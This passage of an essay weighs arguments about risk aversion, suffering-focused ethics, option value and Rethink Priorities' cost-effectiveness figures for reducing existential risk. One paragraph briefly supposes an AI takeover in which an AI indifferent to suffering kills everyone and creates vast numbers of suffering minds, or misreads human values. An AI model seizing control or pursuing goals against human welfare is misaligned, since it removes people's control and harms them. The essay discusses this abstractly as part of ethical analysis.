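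Mogensen objects that this doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have a k of 2, so each values the coin flip at 0.25 × 11, or 2.75, and would refuse it. But total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed, so even a planner who is very cautious about total welfare would see no risk and would flip the coin against both people's wishes.

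Pettigrew anticipates a similar case and replies that any plausible theory that aims at the greatest total welfare will sometimes overrule everyone's preferences. Mogensen accepts that, but says that a planner who overrules those preferences can't claim to act out of respect for them. A planner could respect them by working out how each person would value the gamble and adding up the results. In the example, that means keeping the status quo, which is certain to produce less welfare. Utilitarians, whom Pettigrew's argument addresses, can't accept this.

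Respecting each person's attitude to risk is even harder when the choice affects who will exist. Mogensen argues that a person who might never be born has no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist, so we cannot calculate what the whole gamble is worth to them. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid this problem, but it would leave out nearly everyone in the long-term future.

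He also tests a rule that evaluates each possible population separately and then combines the results using Buchak's theory. In his example, adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome lowers the score from 6.7 to 4.6. The score falls because two outcomes now contain the same people, so the rule groups those outcomes and applies its discount for risk twice. He says that nobody has found a better rule, but doesn't claim to have proved that none exists.

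Mogensen's objection undermines the claim that morality requires everyone to be cautious on behalf of future people. A donor who is cautious herself could still follow the original argument. But as Mogensen points out, an attitude can be rational without being morally acceptable, and it is hard to see why one donor's temperament should influence whether later generations exist.

### Views that give priority to preventing suffering

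Survival can also look bad without risk aversion. Some people think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. Suppose 99% of the people in a future are very happy and 1% suffer terribly. If each life of suffering cancels out w happy lives, the total value is proportional to 99 − w, so the future is worse than nothing when w is above 99.

The researcher Lukas Gloor calls such views *downside-focused*. The term covers any view that implies, given what we know about the world, that we should mainly make bad outcomes less likely, even if the view also values happiness. He suggests, very roughly, that someone who gives extreme suffering about 100 times as much weight as extreme happiness is near the dividing line. Someone who weighs the two equally could also have downside-focused priorities if they were pessimistic enough about the future.

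The SF model assumes that F is positive. If F is −10%, raising S from 80% to 81% lowers the expected value from −0.080 to −0.081. But raising F from −10% to −9% still adds 0.008, as much as raising it from 10% to 11%. So improving the surviving future is good whether F is positive or negative, but preventing extinction is good only if F is positive.

Downside-focused views give the most importance to futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. Gloor imagines a 10% chance that life continues indefinitely much as it is now, on one planet, and another 10% chance that a civilisation spreads through space and fills it with suffering. Lowering the second probability by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every future of the first kind into paradise.

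He doesn't conclude that people with these views should try to cause extinction. Most people want humanity to survive, and he thinks people with different values should cooperate and look for improvements they can all support. Even a purely strategic case for letting a catastrophe happen would be weak. He estimates an 80% to 90% chance that a very large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay the settlement of space, and the civilisation that recovered might have worse values or less stable politics.

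Unlike these catastrophes, AI takeover could kill everyone without stopping expansion into space. An AI indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of suffering minds while pursuing other goals. Gloor therefore thinks that making AI share human values is probably good on downside-focused views as well. He is less certain about attempts that nearly succeed, since an AI that tried to create happy minds but misunderstood happiness could produce more suffering than one with unrelated goals.

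### Can later generations decide?

Someone who doesn't know whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, because later generations will know more. They could still choose extinction if the future looked bad, but nobody can reverse it. This is the argument from *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open.

Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −120. Its expected value is −10, so survival looks slightly worse than extinction. If people could always recognise the bad future and end it painlessly, the expected value would rise to +50. Survival would be worthwhile even if they could stop only slightly more than one in six of the bad futures. A cautious planner with k at 2 would prefer survival only if people could stop about 78% of them.

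The essay *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that even the lower figure may be too high. To end itself for moral reasons, a society would need freedom, goodwill and the ability to coordinate, and a society with those qualities would probably not have become terrible. The worst futures are likely to be controlled by people or AI systems that don't care about suffering. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who likewise argue that later generations good enough to decline to settle space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well anyway.

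Distance could also remove the option. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the same essay quotes, notes that if people settle other star systems before reflecting together on what matters, their civilisations may be too far apart to coordinate. One reader added that careful reflection might not help, because many people have values that would permit great suffering, such as a belief in harsh punishment.

Gloor still gives option value some weight. Later generations might find ways to reduce suffering that nobody has thought of yet, or learn facts that make survival look more or less dangerous. If many people come to value a large, happy civilisation after long reflection, that would be a sign that the future is likely to go well by those standards. He doesn't think option value is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone nearly certain of a downside-focused view, but he thinks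 it matters a good deal for someone who is seriously undecided.

The criticism applies to option value as a reason to prevent extinction. It applies much less to other ways of keeping options open, such as postponing irreversible claims to space, because they help keep the future under the control of people who can still change course.

### Comparing causes under different kinds of caution

In October 2023, Rethink Priorities examined how caution affects the choice between preventing catastrophes, improving global health and helping animals. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* separates three attitudes that people often call risk aversion:

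- wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, which Buchak's theory describes;
- wanting to avoid spending money that makes no difference or does harm;
- distrusting actions whose probabilities are very uncertain, known as ambiguity aversion.

Wanting to make a difference can discourage people from working on existential risk, even if extinction is the worst outcome. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of leaving the outcome unchanged. A donor who wants their own money to have prevented a catastrophe will therefore probably be disappointed, though one who cares about how the world turns out can still value the lower risk.

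A companion report by Laura Duffy at Rethink Priorities counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, so its results don't depend on a vast future. It models several hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk. Two of them reduce risk by almost the same amount on average, about 1.5 hundredths of a percentage point per billion dollars. Each is 90% likely to have some effect. If it does, one has a 10% chance of making things worse and the other has a 45% chance.

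The table compares them with mosquito nets from the Against Malaria Foundation and with campaigns to free hens from cages. The figures are approximate benefits per $1,000, in years of healthy human life or the equivalent, adjusted for each kind of caution.

| Attitude | Risk project, 10% chance of harm | Risk project, 45% chance of harm | Mosquito nets | Cage-free campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
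| Expected value | 200 | 200 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Averse to making no difference (mild) | 2 | −60 | 20 | 800 |
| Averse to ambiguity, but values lower risk in itself (strong) | 100 | 40 | 20 | 600 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes (moderate) | 30 | 30 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes (moderate) and to ambiguity (strong) | 20 | 6 | 20 | 600 |

The figures for hens depend on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer. If those estimates were much lower, cage-free campaigns would have an expected value of about 70, less than that of either risk project.

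Mild aversion to making no difference changes the ranking most. It cuts the value of the safer project by about 99% and makes the other project worse than doing nothing. A donor who maximises expected value would give up saving 10 people for certain in exchange for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. According to the main report, a donor who would require at least a 3% chance should not fund any of the existential risk projects it considers.

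The results for avoiding the worst outcomes are harder to interpret. The companion report says that this kind of caution increases the value of existential risk work relative to other causes, as S^k × F would suggest, but its summary table shows the reverse. Both existential risk projects fall from about ten times as cost-effective as mosquito nets to only slightly better, while the nets and the hen campaigns keep their value. The report doesn't explain the discrepancy, so these figures are weak evidence about whether this kind of caution favours preventing extinction.

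How long the benefits last can matter more than any of this. If preventing a catastrophe protects 10,000 to 100,000 years of human life, the main report finds existential risk projects between five and about a hundred times as cost-effective as the next best options, both on expected value and on Buchak's theory without ambiguity aversion. If it protects only 100 to 1,000 years, existential risk projects are roughly as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns.

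Aversion to making no difference has a serious problem of its own. The essay *Better difference-making views* argues that it tends to favour doing nothing, because almost any action could have unforeseen effects. Suppose a donation has a 1% chance of accidentally causing a disaster and an equal chance of accidentally preventing one just as bad. The donation leaves the overall chance of disaster unchanged, but a donor with k at 2 would count it as a loss equal to about 2% of a disaster. A donor who cares about other people's welfare has little reason to mind which disasters their own money caused if the total danger is the same.

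Caution can also be a reason to divide money between causes. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding, and a donor's whole budget would save 100 lives if given to one that succeeds. With k at 2, giving everything to one charity has a risk-weighted value of 25 lives, while splitting the money equally has a value of about 31, because the chance of saving nobody falls from 50% to 25%. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can each justify dividing donations this way.

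Rethink Priorities has since decided to use several of these theories alongside expected value and to look for options that do well under all of them. For existential risk, this approach favours projects with little chance of backfiring. The safer project in the table has positive value under every attitude to risk shown, although its expected value is no higher than that of the riskier one.
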